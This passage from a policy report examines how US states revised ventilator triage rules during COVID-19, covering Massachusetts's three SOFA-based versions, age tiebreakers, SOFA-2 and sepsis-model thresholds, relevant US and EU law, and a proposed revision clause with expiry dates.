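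An expiry date on Alabama's 2010 ventilator criteria would have settled earlier whether they still applied. The state released new guidelines in February 2020, but the old criteria were still on some state webpages, and it was unclear whether any of them remained in effect. HHS (2020) was concerned that the 2010 criteria could lead hospitals to deny ventilators to people solely because of an intellectual disability or their age. According to JD Supra's *HHS OCR Announces Resolution of First COVID-19 Civil-Rights Investigations*, Alabama removed the links and agreed to state publicly that the 2010 document was not in effect.

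HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) describes broader changes that Utah made after a complaint from the Disability Law Center. The state stopped hospitals from considering long-term life expectancy and removed blanket exclusions based on age, disability or difficulty with daily activities. It also barred hospitals from giving patients lower priority because they would need a ventilator longer than others. This protects disabled patients who recover slowly, but it may save fewer lives, since a ventilator that one patient uses for four weeks could have served two patients for two weeks each. Whether the protection justifies the possible loss of lives is a value judgement that no study of SOFA's accuracy could settle.

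HHS closed the Utah complaint without finding the state liable. This settled the complaint quickly but left other states without a ruling on which provisions were illegal. HHS was still advising Arizona on its standards in May 2021, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Issues Underlying Key Decisions Regarding Scarce Resources* (2021).

### Three versions in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Department of Public Health (2020) issued its first guidance on April 7, aiming to save both lives and years of life. Two days later, a disability coalition asked for specific changes to the guidance in a letter published by the Center for Public Representation (2020). Justice in Aging (2020), which advocates for low-income older people, told the governor that the guidance broke antidiscrimination law.

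The Massachusetts Department of Public Health issued a second version of its triage guidance on April 20 and a third, *Crisis Standards of Care Planning Guidance for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), on October 20. All three versions gave patients 1 point for a SOFA score below 6, 2 for 6 to 9, 3 for 10 to 12 and 4 for anything higher. They then added points for other illnesses and gave priority to patients with the lowest totals.

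| | April 7 | April 20 | October 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 extra points | Illness with a substantial effect on long-term survival | Death likely within 5 years | Never |
| 4 extra points | Death likely within 1 year | Death likely within 1 year | Death likely within 1 year |
| Top tier | 1 to 3 points | 1 to 2 points | 1 to 2 points |
| Tie between adults | Younger age group, then lottery | Younger age group, then essential workers, then lottery | Better chance of survival, then lottery |

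The next table shows the results of applying the three versions to invented patients, on the assumption that the lung disease counted as having a substantial effect on long-term survival.

| Patient | April 7 | April 20 | October 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA 5, heart disease likely to cause death in about 4 years | 3, top tier | 3, middle tier | 1, top tier |
| SOFA 7, lung disease, about 10 years to live | 4, middle tier | 2, top tier | 2, top tier |
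| SOFA 11, no other illness | 3, top tier | 3, middle tier | 3, middle tier |

The patient with heart disease would have dropped a tier after 13 days and regained it six months later. The patient with no other illness would have dropped a tier only because the state narrowed the top one. Massachusetts hadn't started rationing ventilators in April, so no one lost one because of these changes. In a shortage, a revision could have changed a patient's tier overnight. The October guidance covers patients already in intensive care when rationing begins, but not those already scored when the rule changes.

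The October version also tried to correct SOFA's treatment of old kidney damage by limiting patients with known chronic kidney disease to 2 points for creatinine. This often doesn't change a patient's band. Someone with 4 points for failing lungs and 3 for a long-standing creatinine of 4 mg/dL has a SOFA score of 7, which the limit lowers to 6, still in the band from 6 to 9. Ignoring the old kidney damage would lower the score to 4 and move the patient to the best band.

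The first revision was fast, but it reached hospitals in the middle of the surge. A letter of April 24, also published by the Center for Public Representation (2020), acknowledged that hospitals were working the changes into their own protocols while caring for patients. The second revision took six months. The state reconvened its working group in August with additional members, including disability advocates, and then gave the public less than a week to comment on the draft.

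All three versions kept SOFA while warning of its limits. Most of the studies that found it weak in COVID-19 patients came out in 2021 or later, so the state had little evidence to act on. The October guidance asked hospitals to monitor results by race, disability and other characteristics, report signs of unfairness to the state and publish their protocols. If the process needed to change during the emergency, hospital leaders were to use "a fair and transparent process." The guidance set no trigger, deadline or notice period for such changes, so a hospital could still have made Tuesday's change.

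### Taking age out

The April versions of Massachusetts's triage rules broke ties by age group, favoring younger patients because they had had less chance to live through the stages of life. The groups were crude. A healthy 66-year-old came after a frail 64-year-old with the same score, and because the groups overlapped, a 65-year-old belonged to two. Advocates for older people could reasonably object that the tiebreaker ignored everything about a patient except age.

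But age also predicts survival, often better than SOFA does in COVID-19 patients, so removing it from a rule can lead to more deaths, even if planners had included it for another reason. Age still matters with SOFA-2, the 2025 update of the score. Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, studied 64,015 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Among those with a score of 10, 19.3% of patients aged 18 to 44 died, compared with 24.5% of those aged 75 or over. If these rates held in a shortage, always choosing the younger of two such patients would save two or three more lives per 100 ventilators than tossing a coin.

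That gain is modest, but it would probably have been larger for COVID-19, because Hermsen's team found a much wider gap between young and old patients in St. Louis. So the benefit of including age depends on the disease, which planners don't know in advance.

Better prediction isn't enough to justify using age, because few people would accept race as a criterion even if it predicted survival. Defenders reply that age differs from race because everyone who lives long enough becomes old, so a rule that favors the young treats people alike over a lifetime. This is less convincing to someone who is already 80 when the rule takes effect and never benefited from it.

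As a compromise, the October version allowed doctors to consider age as part of a patient's individual chance of survival, but two doctors had to agree before age could be used to choose between patients with equal scores. This avoids a fixed penalty for being old, but two hospitals could give age very different weights. A published formula, such as the one by Hermsen's team that combines SOFA with age, would be more consistent and easier to challenge, but it would also look more like age discrimination. A state could seek legal advice on a formula before the crisis, leave age out at first, and add the formula only if the new disease proved much deadlier for older patients than for younger ones with the same score.

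### SOFA after 29 years

SOFA went unchanged from 1996 until October 2025. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* describes how experts first agreed on possible changes, which researchers then tested with data from 1,319 intensive-care units in nine countries. The data covered ten groups of patients, with death rates from 4.5% to 20.5%. The new score keeps the six organ systems and the range from 0 to 24. The developers considered adding the gut and the immune system but lacked the data or a valid enough measure.

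SOFA-2 describes modern intensive care better, but some of the changes, as Ellen's team applied them, would raise new questions in triage.

| Organ system | Change in SOFA-2 | Question for a ventilator rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Pulse-oximeter readings can replace some arterial blood tests | Will errors in Black patients' readings affect priority? |
| Brain | At least 1 point for anyone on medication for delirium | Should a doctor's choice of drug affect priority? |
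| Kidneys | Maximum points for dialysis | What about people who were on dialysis before they fell ill? |

A state also can't keep its old cut-offs when it switches to the new score. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis* notes that the new score is higher than the old one for 11% of patients and lower for others. In Ellen's study, at least three quarters of patients scored 6 or less. New York's cut-offs would put all of them in the red tier, leaving many of the choices to a lottery.

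SOFA-2 also ranked older patients less accurately, with an AUROC of 0.72 for those aged 75 and over, compared with 0.85 for those aged 18 to 44. The AUROC didn't differ significantly between racial groups, but 14.3% of patients had no recorded race, and they died at nearly twice the overall rate. A hospital that monitored only the recorded groups would therefore miss many of the patients at highest risk.

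No published study seems to have tested SOFA-2 for allocating ventilators. Like the original SOFA, it was designed to describe organ failure. Planners adopted SOFA for triage without testing it for that use, and a state that adopts SOFA-2 without a test would repeat this.

### A new sepsis model and the hospitals that kept the old one

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022, after outside researchers had found that the first version ranked patients poorly and misjudged their risk. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems and found that it did better than the old one in all four. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations used the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

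Revising a rule therefore means publishing a better one and making sure that hospitals stop using the old one. Alabama's forgotten webpages show the need for this second step on a smaller scale.

The new model also needed a different threshold in each place. The table shows the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Score needed | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
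|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's 14. All four sites had already adjusted the model to their own past patients, so local adjustment didn't produce a common threshold and may have made the scores less comparable.

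This is awkward for a ventilator rule, because New York wanted the same cut-offs throughout the state. The state could instead fix the level of risk at which priority changes, and have a central office calculate the matching score for each hospital. Patients with the same estimated risk would then get the same priority, even if their scores differed. But risk also depends on the care a hospital can give, so if the state compared patients across hospitals, those in a poorly staffed one could lose priority because of its shortage of nurses.

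After switching to the new model, the four health systems kept calculating the old scores without acting on them, so Wong and colleagues could compare both versions on the same patients. Triage planners could do the same. The study didn't test whether either version saved lives.

### What the law requires

In the United States, a federal rule under the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination through "patient care decision support tools." These tools don't have to be automated, so the rule covers a SOFA chart on paper. Since May 2025, hospitals that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule doesn't ban these factors outright. Searching for tools that use them is a poor way to find SOFA's racial error, because race isn't one of the score's inputs.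 The general ban on discrimination still applies to SOFA.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software, has a tool much like a revision clause, called a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a product, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress provided for such plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI software two years later. A plan might let a company retrain a sepsis model on recent patients, as long as its accuracy stayed above a stated level. The plan couldn't let the company turn the model into a tool for rationing ventilators, because changes must stay within the product's intended use. A state's written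 guideline isn't a medical device, but the state could use the same format for revising it.

The European Union's AI Act classes emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Suppliers must also keep monitoring the systems after sale. Hospitals must monitor how the systems work and suspend their use if they have reason to think a system presents a serious risk. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the supplier specified at the first assessment don't require a new assessment.

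These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. They would probably not apply to a program that only adds up SOFA points, because the Act isn't meant to cover software that just carries out rules written by people. The law may therefore impose the fewest duties to monitor and revise the oldest and least tested kind of triage rule.

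### A sample revision clause

The sample clause below covers New York's time trials because they caused most of the harm in the New York City simulation. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Data | From the first case, every hospital reports each ventilated patient's tier at 48 hours and survival at 28 days, whether or not it is rationing. |
| Trigger | At least 10 of the last 50 patients fall into the blue tier at 48 hours. |
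| Interim fallback | When hospitals must take ventilators from blue patients, they start with the highest current scores instead of drawing lots. |
| Authority | A state panel confirms or rejects the change within 24 hours. Hospitals may not make changes of their own. |
| Notice | The state publishes the change and its reasons before the next morning's assessments, when it takes effect. |
| Patients already judged | Nobody loses a ventilator because of the change before their next scheduled check. Teams promptly reassess surviving patients who lost or were refused one. |
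| Expiry date | The fallback ends 42 days after it begins, on a date the state announces at the start, unless the panel adopts it and publishes the evidence. If the panel does nothing, hospitals stop taking ventilators away after time trials. |

The trigger uses tiers because a hospital knows a patient's tier within two days, whereas reliable data on outcomes take weeks. Before the pandemic, only two or three in every 50 patients were in the lowest tier at 48 hours. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand groups of 50 would include ten or more such patients by chance. Among the COVID-19 patients in the earlier simulation by Walsh's team, about 30 in every 50 were in the lowest tier, so the state would have been warned almost at once.

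The warning could go off even if the time trials were right, because a disease that killed nearly everyone in the blue tier would also trigger it. The fallback therefore changes only the order in which blue patients lose ventilators. The panel then has 28 days to wait for outcomes and two weeks to analyze them. It should use records from hospitals that aren't rationing, since elsewhere the rule itself affects who dies. In the earlier simulation's data, blue patients whose low scores hadn't improved after two days survived much more often than those who scored above 11, so the panel would have kept the new order.

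If the panel misses its deadline, going back to the lottery would restore a rule already in doubt, while extending the fallback would make a temporary measure permanent without anyone deciding to. Ending withdrawals instead would force new patients to wait, which would give the panel a strong reason to decide on time. Judging by the New York City simulation, ending withdrawals might not increase deaths overall.

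The guideline as a whole also needs an expiry date, perhaps three years after publication, with an automatic extension if that date falls during an emergency. Before approving the clause, officials could try it on the simulation platform that Walsh and colleagues described in 2026. The platform's patients all fell ill in the first wave and came from one hospital system, so a clause that worked well for them would still need testing with another disease.
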